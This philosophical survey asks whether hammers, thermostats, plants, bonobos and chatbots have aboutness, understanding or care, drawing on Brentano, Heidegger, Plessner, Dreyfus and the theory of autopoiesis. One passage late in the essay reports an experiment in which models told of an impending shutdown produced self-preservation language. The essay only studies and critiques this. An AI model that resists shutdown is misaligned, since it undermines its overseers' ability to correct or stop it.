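# Whether tools, plants, animals, people and artificial systems can understand and be about the world

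## The question and the terms it uses

People think about things, want things and understand things, while a stone does none of this. Philosophers have disagreed since antiquity about where plants, animals and machines belong between the two, and about whether they differ in kind or only in degree. Biologists and psychologists have since run experiments on the question, which now also extends to computer programs that hold conversations.

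Five cases cover most of the disagreement. A hammer is for driving nails, but nobody supposes that it wants to drive them. A thermostat switches the heating on when the room cools and off when it warms, and people say, half joking, that it "thinks" the room is cold. A bean shoot moves in slow circles as it grows until it touches a pole, then winds around it. A bonobo, an ape closely related to the chimpanzee, follows a person's game of pretend. A chatbot, a program set up for conversation, answers questions about hammers, beans and bonobos, and some versions also book trains or send emails. The question is what each of these is about, wants and understands, if anything.

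Everyday speech doesn't reliably settle which things can understand. Jonathan Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, grants that there is a real analogy between thermostats and thinking animals, and suggests why people still resist it. He holds that words like "thinks" and "wants" are justified only when they unify episodes that would otherwise have nothing in common, and people feel sure that a thermostat has no such episodes. Appearances can mislead us too. Daniel Dennett, in *Kinds of Minds* (1996), describes how time-lapse film makes a growing plant look like a boxer, ducking and weaving towards the light. At normal speed the impression vanishes, though the plant has done the same things. Dennett denies that plants have minds, but asks what speed could have to do with it.

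### Aboutness

Philosophers call aboutness *intentionality*, from a Latin verb for pointing or aiming. In *Intentionality*, Dennett and Haugeland (1987) introduce the term by contrasting things that are about something, such as a belief about icebergs or a film about Paris, with things that are not, such as an iceberg or Paris itself.

Franz Brentano brought the idea of intentionality into modern philosophy in 1874, in *Psychology from an Empirical Standpoint*. He wanted to distinguish what psychology studies from what physics studies, and his answer was that a mental act always has an object. When people judge, they affirm or deny something, and when they love or hate, they love or hate something. Brentano thought no physical phenomenon has an object in this way. He concluded that intentionality is the mark of the mental, meaning that everything mental has it and nothing else does.

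Tim Crane argues in *Brentano's concept of intentional inexistence* that when Brentano used the phrase "intentional inexistence" in 1874, he meant existence *in* the mental act, as a heard sound exists in the hearing of it. Many later readers misread it as non-existence. At the time, Brentano believed that science studies only appearances, so a thought of Paris and a thought of Pegasus were on the same footing, and the fact that Pegasus does not exist raised no special problem. It became a problem once he held, by 1911, that thoughts concern real things outside the mind. In an appendix of that year he had to admit that for someone who thinks of something, "the object of his thinking need not exist at all".

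That admission gives one of the two marks by which philosophers now recognise intentionality: a state can be about something that does not exist. An ordinary relation requires both things to exist. Cleopatra can kiss Caesar only if there is a Caesar, but someone can love Anna Karenina, an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality*. Dennett and Haugeland's example is a two-ton diamond, which somebody can want although there has never been one. The person wants the diamond itself rather than the idea of it, because they already have the idea.

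The other mark is that a state can be wrong. Somebody can believe the milk is in the fridge when it isn't. In 1957 the American philosopher Roderick Chisholm turned both marks into a test for sentences. "John believes that angels have wings" can be true whether or not angels exist, and whether or not they have wings. Chisholm added that replacing one name for a thing with another can change whether such a sentence is true. If Jones is the Mad Strangler, a person sitting next to Jones is sitting next to the Mad Strangler. But, as Dennett and Haugeland point out, that person can believe that Jones is harmless without believing that the Mad Strangler is. So a belief involves a way of thinking of its object as well as the object itself.

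Knowing and seeing look like clear cases of aboutness, but they fail the test, because nobody can know something false or see a person who isn't there (except in the sense of seeming to). It seems better to treat the marks as signs of a general capacity. A creature whose states concern the world can be wrong about it, even if some of those states count as knowledge only when they are right. The marks already help distinguish the five cases. If a bonobo really keeps track of a drink that exists only in a game, it does something that no hammer does. A thermostat does not seem to do it either, since it responds only to the temperature that reaches it.

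Three related ideas are easily confused with aboutness, and the first is intention. Intending is one kind of mental state, and Speaks (2007) stresses in *Intentionality* that it is one example of aboutness among many, no more central than believing or judging. A memory of last summer, for example, is about last summer without being a plan to do anything.

Consciousness is also a separate matter from aboutness. In the sense that philosophers mostly argue about, a state is conscious when there is something it is like to be in it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consciousness and Intentionality* uses this sense to contrast consciousness with aboutness. A person in dreamless sleep still believes that Paris is in France, and presumably feels nothing. Pain seems to be a feeling that is about nothing, though Speaks notes that people feel pains in particular places, so a pain may be about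 a part of the body. Philosophers dispute whether all aboutness ultimately depends on consciousness, and the definition doesn't settle this.

Intelligence is also different from being about something. A chess program can beat any human player, but it is still an open question whether its internal states are about the board in their own right. A toddler's request for juice is about juice, even though making it doesn't require solving a hard problem.

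### Original and derived intentionality

Words, maps and fuel gauges also have intentionality, which is a problem for Brentano's claim that only minds have it. The usual reply is that these things have only *derived* intentionality, the aboutness that a thing has only because people use it or interpret it. *Original* intentionality (some authors say "intrinsic") is the aboutness that a thing has by itself, without anyone interpreting it. Speaks defines original intentionality more strictly, as aboutness that no other aboutness explains.

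The word "milk" on a shopping list is about milk because somebody wrote it down to remember what to buy. Without the writer and everyone else who reads English, it would just be graphite on paper. Dennett, who uses this example, also borrows a sentence from the philosopher W. V. O. Quine to show that marks alone are not enough to determine meaning. "Our mothers bore us" may be a complaint about boredom or a remark about birth, and one has to ask the author which.

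Elizabeth Anscombe used a shopping list in 1957 to make a different point, but her example also shows that the people using a list decide what counts as a mistake. A shopper uses the list as an instruction, so if the basket doesn't match it, the shopper has made a mistake. A detective can use the same words as a record of what the shopper buys, and then a mismatch is an error in the list.

One well-developed account, which Speaks traces to the philosopher Paul Grice, explains the meaning of words in terms of what speakers mean. First, a speaker means something by an utterance when they intend it to produce a belief in the hearer, partly because the hearer recognises that intention. Second, a word's meaning in a community depends on what members mean, or would mean, when they use it. Critics reply that people also think in words, with no audience to influence. Most philosophers still expect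 some explanation of language in terms of mind to work, though agreement is far from universal.

The thermostat fits the same pattern. Suppose a lamp warms the air around it, so the heating stays off while the room gets colder. Nothing in the device determines whether it has made a mistake about the room or responded correctly to the warm air. The householder calls it a mistake because they wanted a warm room. Dennett and Haugeland make the same point with the coin tester in an American vending machine, which sometimes accepts worthless metal discs. Only the shared intentions of its designers, owners and users make it a detector of quarters rather than a perfectly working detector of quarters-or-discs.

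In 1987, Dennett and Haugeland also described something very like a chatbot, a computer that contains an encyclopedia and answers typed questions. Naive users may feel that they are communicating with a person. According to the familiar view, the machine is still a tool, and it is about things only because people built it for their own ends. Dennett and Haugeland call this a persuasive theme but "not really an argument". That seems fair, because the view is a conviction about artifacts and includes no reason why an artifact could never have aboutness of its own.

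Much of what philosophers say about machines depends on this distinction. John Searle, for example, relies on it when he holds that computers borrow all their meaning from people. Dennett thinks it marks no deep divide, because a memorized shopping list gets its meaning from its role in a person's activities, just as a paper one does. In *Evolution, Error and Intentionality* (1988), he tries to trace the disagreement to whether there is always a fact about what a person's mental state really means, even if no interpreter could discover it. Believers in original intentionality hold that there is. Dennett holds that interpreting a person is the same kind of task as interpreting a vending machine, only much richer. On the first view, it makes sense to look for a line somewhere among the five cases, but on Dennett's they may differ only by degree.

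### Three things people mean by understanding

"Understanding" is a looser word than "intentionality", and people use it for at least three accomplishments.

One sense of understanding is grasping a meaning, as when somebody understands the Finnish word for milk. Critics of chatbots usually have this sense in mind. In *Non-Human Words*, Rees (2022) found that nearly all the critics of GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, complained that it did not understand what words meant, however well it used them.

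Understanding can also mean grasping how things are connected. A tenant may know that the boiler cuts out on cold mornings, but a plumber who understands why can predict what will happen if someone bleeds the radiators.

Understanding can also mean practical know-how, such as a good carpenter's understanding of wood. A person can have it without being able to explain it, as a child may ride a bicycle without knowing what keeps it upright. Theoretical knowledge doesn't guarantee the skill either, since a physicist who can calculate the forces may still be unable to ride.

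All three senses of understanding require an ability that carries over to new cases. A tourist who has memorised a sentence from a phrasebook but is helpless when a word changes doesn't understand it in any of these senses. But something can understand in one sense and not another, and many arguments about animals and machines go wrong because the parties have different senses in mind. A bonobo that cracks a nut with a stone has know-how, whether or not it understands any words. A chatbot can give a sound explanation of how to ride a bicycle without ever having ridden one, so asking whether it "understands bicycles" is asking several questions at once.

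### Aristotle's ladder and Descartes's tests

Aristotle gave the oldest systematic answer to the question about kinds. By "soul" he meant a principle of life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's Psychology* explains that his psychology therefore covered every living thing, not only those with minds. In *On the Soul*, he lists the powers living things can have: nutrition, appetite, perception, movement from place to place, and thought. Plants have only the nutritive power. Animals also have perception, and whatever perceives must have appetite too, since appetite includes desire and wish. Human beings can also think. These distinctions are traditionally simplified to three souls, the nutritive, the perceiving and the reasoning.

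On this ladder, the bean plant feeds and grows but does not want anything, because wanting comes with perceiving. The bonobo perceives and wants. The hammer and the thermostat have no place on the ladder because they are not alive. Kant later also distinguished organisms from machines such as watches. Aristotle thought that any mortal creature with reason also has the lower powers, so the chatbot is hard to place because it writes reasoned prose but does not eat.

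René Descartes replaced the ladder with a single division, with people on one side and animals and machines on the other. In the *Discourse on the Method* (1637), he proposed two tests for telling a real person from a machine built to look like one, and thought that the same tests separate people from animals. The first is the free use of language. In the passage that Rees quotes, Descartes says that magpies and parrots can pronounce words but cannot speak in a way that shows they think what they are saying. People born deaf and mute, he adds, usually invent signs of their own. The test is therefore whether someone can put signs together to express a thought, with or without a voice.

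The second test is flexible action. A machine might do many things as well as a person or better, but it would fail at others, and those failures would show that it was a machine. Descartes argues that a machine needs a particular arrangement of parts for each action, whereas reason is "an universal instrument" that serves on every occasion. He concludes that no machine could in practice contain enough arrangements to handle every situation in life.

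Language models raise problems for both tests. Rees argues that GPT-3 broke the exclusive link between words and human beings, and with it the modern picture of people as the only things that talk. One can accept the first claim without the second. Most critics of chatbots grant that these systems are fluent but deny that they understand, which amounts to giving up Descartes's view that free use of language proves thought. The second test depends on the assumption that a machine needs a separate device for every task, and the way language models are built puts that assumption in doubt.

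### How a language model becomes an agent

A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, that is first trained to predict what comes next in a text. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) describes the steps. Software cuts the text into pieces called tokens ("unhappiness" might become "un", "h" and "appiness") and turns each into a list of numbers. Layers of the network then change each list based on the text before it, so that "bat" loses its association with animals if "baseball" came earlier. The network outputs a probability for every possible next token, and training adjusts the network's numbers slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. After training on enormous amounts of text, the model can translate, summarise and answer questions without separate training for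 each. Developers then train it further on examples of following instructions and on feedback from people who rate its answers. Many models are also trained to write out intermediate steps before they reply, and many now take in images and sound, which are converted into tokens like the text. A model by itself only produces output. To make it an agent, developers connect it to a program that carries out the commands it writes, such as a web search or a change to a file, adds the results to the text in front of the model, and runs it again until the task is finished or someone stops it.

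## How Heidegger and Plessner distinguish tools, plants, animals and people

Brentano began with a single mental act and its object, such as a thought of Paris. In the 1920s two German philosophers, Martin Heidegger (1889–1976) and Helmuth Plessner (1892–1985), asked how a being must relate to its surroundings before it can think about anything in them. Both concluded that tools, plants, animals and people differ in kind, though they distinguished them in different ways. Heidegger's account later became one of the main philosophical arguments against the idea that computers understand, and several recent papers apply it to language models.

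### A hammer and its web of purposes

In *Being and Time* (1927), Heidegger describes how things appear to people who are using them. Someone who walks into a room first sees a place to live in, not a space between four walls whose use they have to work out, and the chair and the lamp make sense as parts of that place. Heidegger calls such things *equipment*, and he holds that a single piece of equipment makes no sense without the rest. A hammer is for hammering, people hammer to fasten boards, and the boards keep out the weather to give somebody shelter. The chain ends with that person, because shelter is part of how someone lives and isn't for anything further.

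People mostly grasp this web by using things. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Martin Heidegger*, the less we stare at a hammer and the more we use it, the better we know it as equipment. Heidegger therefore puts know-how before theory, so that a carpenter who never thinks about hammers understands them better than a visitor who weighs and measures one.

Heidegger calls this web a *world*, in the sense in which people speak of the world of farming or of the theatre. The chapter *Being-in-the-World in General as the Basic State of Dasein* ("Dasein" is his term for the kind of being that each of us is) distinguishes being in a world from being in a container. Water is in a glass by taking up space inside the glass, whereas a person is in a world by being at home in it. Even when no gap remains between a chair and a wall, Heidegger denies that the chair touches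 the wall, because touching in his sense requires encountering the wall, and a chair cannot encounter anything.

Heidegger writes *being-in-the-world* with hyphens because he thinks it is a single condition. People don't first exist and then choose to relate to things. Even neglecting a task or resting is a way of dealing with things. He calls the underlying structure *care*. People care, in this technical sense, because how their lives go is an open question for them, and they act with some possible future in view. He doesn't mean worry or melancholy, since cheerful people care too.

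For Heidegger, our use of things involves other people from the start. A tailor cuts a coat to fit whoever will wear it, a walker keeps to the edge of a field because somebody has sown it, and a moored boat belongs to somebody even when nobody is around. Heidegger calls this involvement with others *being-with*. He thinks it holds even for hermits, because only a being whose existence already involves others can miss them.

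*Being and Time* contains little about living things other than humans. Heidegger remarked there that one can define life only "in a privative manner", by starting from the human case and taking something away. Soon afterwards, in *Phenomenological Interpretations of Kant's Critique of Pure Reason*, he grouped plants and animals together as life. He said that they don't merely lie about like rocks and are in some way oriented towards what surrounds them, but that it is doubtful whether they have a world. He did not explain there what this orientation consists in.

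### The stone, the animal and the human being

Heidegger's longest attempt to draw these distinctions is his 1929–30 lecture course, *The Fundamental Concepts of Metaphysics*. It proposes three theses: the stone is worldless, the animal is poor in world, and the human being is world-forming. A stone on a path presses on the ground, but the ground isn't there for it at all. A lizard basking on the stone has sought it out, and will look for it again if somebody moves the lizard away. So the lizard has some access to the stone, but Heidegger doubts that it meets the stone *as* a stone, something whose minerals one could ask about. He suggests writing the word "rock" and crossing it out, to show that what the lizard is lying on is there for it, though not as a rock.

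The most important ability in these lectures is taking something as something. A person can take the same rock as a seat, a weapon or a geological sample, or leave it alone. In the chapter *The Thematic Exposition of the Problem of World*, Heidegger treats this ability as one of the marks of having a world and says no animal has it.

A hammer belongs to a world but doesn't have one. Heidegger compares tools with organs through the example of a pen and an eye, which both seem to be for something. A finished pen is ready for writing, but it has no capacity to write, and nothing in it tends towards writing. An eye can't be stored until somebody needs it, and on its own it is no longer really an eye. Heidegger says that the capacity has the organ, rather than the organ having the capacity, since it is the organism that sees, and it grows eyes because it is the kind of thing that can see.

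Heidegger supports this with an example from biology. Certain single-celled creatures have no permanent gut. An opening forms around a piece of food and becomes in turn a mouth, a stomach, an intestine and an anal tract. The creature's ability to feed must therefore exist before any organ for feeding does. A machine may run by itself, but somebody else has to build and repair it, whereas an organism produces, regulates and renews itself within limits. The later theory of autopoiesis defines life as this self-production. Heidegger refused to explain the difference between machines and organisms by a special life force, which he thought explained nothing.

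### The tick and the bee

Heidegger relied for his account of animals on the biologist Jakob von Uexküll, who used the word *Umwelt* for the part of its surroundings that an animal can perceive and act on. Uexküll's best-known example, published in 1934, after Heidegger's lectures, is the tick. It has no eyes. It waits on a twig until it smells butyric acid from a mammal's skin, then lets go. If it lands on something warm, it feels its way to a spot with little hair, bores in and drinks. It will drink any liquid at the right temperature. The colour, shape and voice of a passing deer are not part of the tick's *Umwelt*.

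Uexküll said that the tick has a small world of its own. Heidegger admired Uexküll's observations but objected to the word "world", because he thought a tick's surroundings differed from a person's world in more than size. His main evidence was an experiment on a bee.

Heidegger argues that whatever sets off an animal's drives absorbs the animal, which can't step back and consider the thing. He calls this condition *captivation* and illustrates it with an experiment on a bee. When an experimenter sets the bee in front of a bowl that holds more honey than it can drink, it stops after a while and flies off. But if the experimenter carefully cuts away its abdomen while it is drinking, the bee goes on sucking as the honey runs out behind. Heidegger concludes that the bee never recognised the honey as present, let alone as plentiful. In an intact bee, fullness blocks the drive to drink, and another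 drive takes over and sends the bee back to the hive.

The experiment shows only that a signal from the abdomen normally stops the drinking. Damage to the hypothalamus can leave people hungry however much they eat, and nobody infers that they can't recognise food as food. Heidegger says he chose insects deliberately, because the behaviour of higher animals looks so much like ours that the difference is hard to see. That is a sensible way to choose an illustration, but evidence about bees can't establish a thesis about all animals, including bonobos.

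Bees may be more capable than Heidegger thought. He reports that bees shut in a dark box for a few hours set off for home at the wrong angle, and that the error matches how far the sun has moved. He took this as a sign that the sun simply drives them along. Karl von Frisch later found that bees do allow for the sun's movement during the day.

### Plessner's levels

Heidegger's three theses leave out plants, but Plessner had already included them in *Levels of Organic Life and the Human* (1928), whose scheme starts with boundaries. A stone's edge is just where the stone stops and the air begins. A living body has a boundary that belongs to it, in the sense that the body takes some things in through this boundary, keeps others out and so holds itself apart from its surroundings. Plessner derives his levels from the different ways a body could organise this relation.

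Plessner says plants have *open form*. A plant spreads its leaves and roots outward and exchanges light, water and salts directly with its surroundings. No central organ collects what happens at the surface and directs a response. The parts are fairly independent, which is why a gardener can grow a new plant from a cutting. On this account, the circling of a bean shoot is real movement, but the bean has no center that directs it.

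Animals have *closed form*. Sensing and moving are separate functions, and in animals with a brain, a centre lies between them. The centre puts a gap between what happens to the animal and what it does, so the animal can hold back or try something else. Such an animal is a body and also has a body, which it can steer. It lives from its centre and perceives a here and now, but it isn't aware of the centre.

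Human beings have the same centred body as animals, but can also stand back from their own centre, which Plessner calls *excentric positionality*. A person can see themselves as one body among others, act a part, or be ashamed of how they look to a stranger. Plessner thought this ability also leaves people without a given way to live, so they have to lead their lives with the help of tools, customs and laws. It also explains why they share a world, because someone who can look at their own position from outside already knows that there are other positions, even when alone. This idea is close to Heidegger's being-with, although Plessner arrives at it through his account of the body.

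Plessner's scheme has a practical advantage over Heidegger's because researchers can begin to investigate whether a creature has a centre that coordinates it, or whether it can take an outside view of itself. Biological findings could therefore overturn his classifications. For example, if researchers found that a bean plant gathers signals from its parts and adjusts its whole growth to them, they would have to ask whether a centre has to be an organ.

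### Whether "poor" measures animals by a human standard

Heidegger denied that calling animals "poor in world" ranked them below people. He said that an amoeba is as complete in its way as an elephant, that a falcon sees better than we do, and that no animal can sink as low as a human being. But he recognized that animals might be poor only in comparison with people. Being poor in something means being deprived of it, and an animal that knows nothing of world can hardly miss it. He considered giving up the thesis for this reason, but in the end he kept it as an unsolved problem.

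Jacques Derrida argued in *Of Spirit* (1987) that the word "poverty" still measures animals against people, even though Heidegger denied ranking them. In *The Animal That Therefore I Am* he asked whether people ever encounter a thing purely as what it is, apart from their own needs and interests. If nobody does, the "as" no longer clearly separates people from animals.

Heidegger's later work partly supports Derrida. Andrew Mitchell, in the chapter *Earth* of *The Fourfold*, warns against reading the lectures as Heidegger's final view. In 1936 Heidegger was harsher, writing that plants and animals "have no world". He then dropped the ranking, and in his late writings stones, waters, plants and animals all help make up a world, which is no longer exclusive to humans.

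The objection succeeds against the word "poor", but it leaves open whether a given animal can take something as something. We can ask that question about the animal without comparing it to humans, as Plessner nearly does by building his levels from the bottom up.

### Computers that don't give a damn

Hubert Dreyfus used Heidegger's ideas to criticize artificial intelligence, most fully in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). Researchers at the time were trying to write down what people know as facts and rules. Dreyfus replied that the list would never end, because a program also needs to know which facts matter at the moment, and a rule for that needs further rules for applying it. He argued that people avoid this regress because they are already familiar with the situation they are in. Shakeri (2026), in *The Metaphysics We Train*, uses Dreyfus's terms to restate the contrast, saying that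 a program "counts out" the alternatives while a person "zeros in" on what is relevant. Dreyfus also doubted that computers would beat chess champions, and Shakeri grants that this was wrong. Neural networks are a bigger problem for Dreyfus's argument than the chess mistake, because they learn what is relevant from examples and need no list of rules.

John Haugeland made a version of the argument that doesn't depend on rules. In 1979 he wrote that "the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers don't give a damn". Rousse (2026), in *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI*, places this remark in a tradition that runs from Heidegger through Dreyfus. One of Haugeland's examples is a man who left his raincoat in the bathtub because it was still wet. Readers know at once that "it" refers to the coat because they know why people put wet coats in bathtubs.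 But Haugeland thought that to see why a character feels humiliated, a reader also needs some self-respect to lose. On this view, giving a damn is a condition of understanding, so a system can't understand first and acquire concerns later.

Brian Cantwell Smith developed the idea in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), where he distinguishes *reckoning*, or calculation, from *judgment*. Suppose a navigation program still shows a bridge that has collapsed. A driver who sees the gap brakes and stops trusting the map, because the driver cares about the road itself. The program can update its entry if new data arrive, but Smith would say that it isn't answerable to the road as the driver is, because getting the world right makes no difference to it. Judgment in his sense requires a commitment to getting the world right. He found no sign of that commitment in the systems of his day,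 though he didn't claim that no machine could ever have it.

### Heideggerian readings of language models

Language models are a harder case than the systems Dreyfus considered, because they represent each word by its relations to other words. This resembles Heidegger's web, in which a hammer makes sense through its relations to nails, boards and weather. Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate*, accept the resemblance and use it to explain why the models are so fluent. But they call the models' web "flat" because its words refer only to other words, and the models have no past or future of their own, no mood and no care to rule out a continuation that sounds right but makes no sense. They think this is why language models produce confident falsehoods, and why more data won't fix the problem.

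Shakeri concludes that language models are worldless and that people should treat them as equipment, which, like a good hammer, works best when users stop noticing it. The user supplies the purpose and bears the risk. On this view, a false answer is a fault in an instrument, not a lie. Shakeri distinguishes *uncertainty*, which a model can express as odds of 60 to 40 between two readings of a sentence, from *ambiguity*, where someone has to commit themselves and live with the result.

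In *Being-in-the-World-Model*, the blogger millermanschool uses the same philosophy to argue that language models are closer to having a world than "world models", programs that learn to predict how objects move and scenes change. Many AI researchers regard world models as the more promising route to real understanding, but the blogger argues that a Heideggerian should think nearly the opposite. World models deal with things inside a world, whereas language articulates the web of meaning that lets anything show up as a thing in the first place. The blogger makes this case even if most of what language models produce is what Heidegger called idle talk, and adds that they respond differently when a prompt is urgent or despairing, which might be a distant analogue of mood.

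That last suggestion is weak, because people write differently under stress and a system trained to predict their writing would pick up the difference anyway. The main argument is stronger than it looks, since Ackermann and Emanuilov accept half of it. Both sides agree that language reflects the web of human purposes and that the models have absorbed this structure. They disagree about whether absorbing it is a step towards having a world or only gives the models a very detailed record of somebody else's. Heidegger would probably have said the second, since he insisted that having a world is not a matter of degree, and on that view nothing can be closer to having one.

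### Whether care rules machines out by definition

Shakeri ties care to mortality, arguing that a model doesn't care because it faces no death and so has nothing at stake, and that better algorithms won't change this. One could object that organisms are optimisers too, since brains also work to reduce their prediction errors. Shakeri answers that a zebra does this in the course of staying alive, while a model has nothing beyond the number that training reduces. But then no performance could count as evidence that a machine cares, and one can fairly complain that the definition settles the question in advance.

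A good definition may do that, but it can't show that understanding requires care, and the argument needs that step. Heidegger's reason for thinking that understanding requires care is that a thing is a hammer only in light of somebody's purposes. This shows that there would be no hammers without beings that care. It doesn't obviously follow that each individual who understands hammers must care about something, because they might have learned from others what hammers are for.

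Other accounts of care leave more room for machines to have it. Rousse describes care as a set of skills that people can cultivate, which include being open to what calls for attention, putting a vague concern into words, committing oneself without guarantees, and coordinating promises with others. Care in this sense is not a feeling, and it is morally neutral, since even drug cartels care about their business. Rousse worries that people will lose these skills by handing them over to machines. But if care is a set of skills, one could investigate whether a machine has some of them. Ackermann and Emanuilov go further and suggest building "minimal" forms of concern, such as artificial drives, into a model to steady what it writes.

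### Whether a lack of care predicts failures

If understanding requires care, systems without care should fail in some ways. Ackermann and Emanuilov, unusually, predict specific failures, which are mistakes about historical order, moods that a text can't sustain, absurd uses of objects and disregard for cultural setting. They illustrate these with seven outputs from GPT-4, an OpenAI model released in 2023. Given a text with the flashlight in the drawer and the batteries on the shelf, the model put the flashlight on the shelf. It also wrote that a man without an umbrella reached for sunscreen because heavy rain was forecast, and that a boy in East Berlin learned early that capitalism was best.

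The explanation fits these odd mistakes, but seven examples are weak evidence for it. Ackermann and Emanuilov give one output for each prompt, don't count how often the error occurs, and don't compare these tasks with equally hard ones that require no care. They concede that current frontier models are less likely to make one of the main errors they cite, a story in which Aristotle learns from Galileo. They attribute the improvement to "scaffolding", meaning further training and outside tools that filter the output while the underlying network stays flat. That may be so, but if added training and tools can remove the errors, we can't use lack of care to predict what a finished chatbot will get wrong. They also wrongly assume that such a network can never decline to answer because it must always produce another word. The next words can be "I don't know", and developers can train a model to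 make that answer more likely.

Their experiment has a similar difficulty. They told each of twelve models that it was about to be shut down, ten times in each of three conditions. Ten of the twelve used more self-preservation language when given a fictional history of their reasoning, and most used less when reminded that they have no self or goals. Ackermann and Emanuilov conclude that the models were recombining what people have written about survival. That is plausible, but anyone who thinks that models continue a text to fit what came before would expect the same result, whatever they believe about care.

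Shakeri, more cautiously, uses the absence of care to show what kind of thing these systems are, not to replace technical explanations of why they fail. In one example, a hospital program saves money by denying treatment to expensive patients. The program fails because its designers chose a bad objective. Shakeri adds that it could never ask whether cost was the right thing to minimise, whereas a manager might feel that something was wrong. Yet a chatbot can write a paragraph objecting to the scheme. Shakeri could reply that nothing troubles the chatbot when it does so, but that reply is about who has something to lose rather than about performance. Having something to lose bears more on who should be responsible for a decision than on who can understand one.

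So no one has yet predicted a lasting failure from a lack of care. A fairer test would be to choose in advance some tasks that need care and some equally difficult ones that don't, then check whether models still do worse on the first group as they improve.

### Verdicts on the five cases

A hammer is for driving nails only because people build things. It belongs to their world and has no world of its own. Heidegger would put a thermostat in the same class. He accepted that machines can run by themselves, but a thermostat's purpose still comes from the people who made it and want a warm room. In Plessner's terms, neither object maintains a boundary of its own.

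The bean plant differs in kind from both, because its ability to climb is its own and produces the shoots it climbs with. Heidegger holds that plants are oriented towards their surroundings but have no world. For Plessner, the bean has an open form, with no centre from which it could look for a pole, so saying it is "seeking a support" would be a figure of speech.

The bonobo perceives and acts from a centre, and things are present to it in a way they never are to the bean. Heidegger would still deny that it takes anything *as* anything. This verdict looks the least secure, because an ape that follows a game of pretend seems to treat an empty cup as a full one without being fooled, and that is hard to describe without the word "as". Plessner's distinction between animals and people is safer, since following a game doesn't obviously require standing back from oneself.

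On most Heideggerian readings, a chatbot is equipment. Connecting it to software that books trains changes little, because the journey matters only to the traveller. Plessner's levels build on one another, as Aristotle's powers do, so a thing with no living boundary can't reach the level of self-distance, even if it writes "I" fluently. Whether these conclusions could change depends on the version of the argument. If developers gave a chatbot drives of its own, Ackermann and Emanuilov might have to reconsider, but Shakeri would still ask whether it could die.

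## The view that only living things have purposes of their own

The claim that only something that can die has anything at stake doesn't depend on the rest of Heidegger's philosophy. Several philosophers and biologists argue for it from the way living things work. A living thing's parts wear out, and it dies if it stops replacing them. Some things therefore help it to go on and others harm it, whatever anybody else thinks of them. This gives the organism a point of view, in the minimal sense that things are good or bad for it, and proponents trace all meaning back to that. They conclude that present machines, which don't have to remake themselves, have only the purposes that people give them. Critics mostly accept the chemistry but dispute the conclusions about meaning that proponents draw from it.

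### Kant's watch and tree

Kant, in *The Critique of Judgement* (1790), asked how an organism differs from a machine. In a watch, one wheel turns another and every part is there for the sake of the rest, but no wheel makes another wheel. A watch doesn't replace lost parts, repair itself or produce other watches. The cause of its parts lies outside it, in a watchmaker who had an idea of the whole.

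Kant says that a tree is "both cause and effect of itself". It produces other trees of its kind, and it grows by converting what it takes in into its own kind of material. Its parts also sustain one another. The tree makes its leaves, and the leaves keep the tree alive, so stripping them off repeatedly kills it.

Kant was more cautious than most of his successors. He thought we can't understand even a blade of grass without treating its parts as serving the whole, but he took this as a rule for investigating organisms, not as knowledge of what produces them. Strictly speaking, he wrote, the organisation of nature has "nothing analogous to any causality we know". So his comparison doesn't establish that a tree really has purposes, and later writers needed a further argument to show that it does.

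### Feedback and the torpedo

By the 1940s engineers were building machines that corrected their own course, which no watch of Kant's day could do. Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics* describes how the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The project failed, but it led Wiener to think about purpose in terms of *negative feedback*, in which a system acts to reduce the gap between its current state and a target.

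*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) defines teleological behaviour as behaviour controlled by negative feedback. A clock's behaviour isn't teleological, because its movement, though orderly, isn't towards any final condition. But the paper calls a torpedo that steers by signals from its target "intrinsically purposeful". By the same definition, a thermostat has a purpose, since it acts on the difference between the room's temperature and the setting.

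Rosenblueth and colleagues took their most persuasive example from neurology. A patient with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps coordinate movement, may show no obvious problem at rest. But when the patient lifts a glass of water, the hand swings more and more widely as it nears the mouth, and the water spills. If a machine that follows a moving light overcorrects whenever it swings past, its swings also get wider, until it misses the light altogether. Rosenblueth and colleagues suggested that the patient and the machine have the same fault. They granted that organisms and machines differ greatly in structure, but they knew of no difference in kind that would require studying them by different methods.

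Hans Jonas, a former student of Heidegger, objected in "A Critique of Cybernetics" (1953) that feedback doesn't show whose purpose a torpedo serves, though it may well explain how the hand finds the mouth. He distinguished serving a purpose from having one. The torpedo serves the purpose of the people who fire it. In an animal, a want connects what it perceives with what it does, and Jonas thought the cyberneticists had left the want out. He traced wanting to metabolism, which an organism has to keep going in order to exist, whereas a machine still exists when it is switched off.

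This seems right about the torpedo, but Jonas's contrast is less clear than it looks. Laboratories keep bacteria frozen for years, with almost no metabolism, then thaw and revive them. A defender can reply that the frozen cell is only suspended, and that a *running* cell rebuilds itself as it wears out, which a running computer doesn't do. That reply works, but it makes self-repair the important difference, rather than whether something can be switched off.

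Reproduction is a more serious problem. A common bean plant puts its reserves into its seeds and then dies. If an organism's purposes all come from its need to keep itself alive, then making seeds, the plant's largest effort, has no purpose. One could count the plant's descendants as part of what it maintains, but then the purpose no longer depends on what is good for the individual.

### From self-production to self-regulation

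In the early 1970s the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela restated Kant's idea in chemical terms. They called a system *autopoietic*, or self-producing, if its processes continually make the components that carry out those processes, along with a boundary that holds them together. A living cell is the standard example. Its reactions build its membrane, and the membrane keeps the ingredients close enough to react. A soap bubble isn't autopoietic, because it doesn't make its own film. Maturana and Varela concluded that "living as a process is a process of cognition", so in their view even a bacterium knows its surroundings in some way.

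Thompson (2011), in *Living Ways of Sense Making*, explains why self-production alone isn't enough for something to have purposes of its own. Chemists have made tiny sacs that catalyse the production of their own membrane and mend tears in it. These count as autopoietic, or self-producing, in a minimal sense, but they have no metabolism inside and don't adjust to changes around them. Thompson, who had worked with Varela, concludes that a living thing needs more than self-production.

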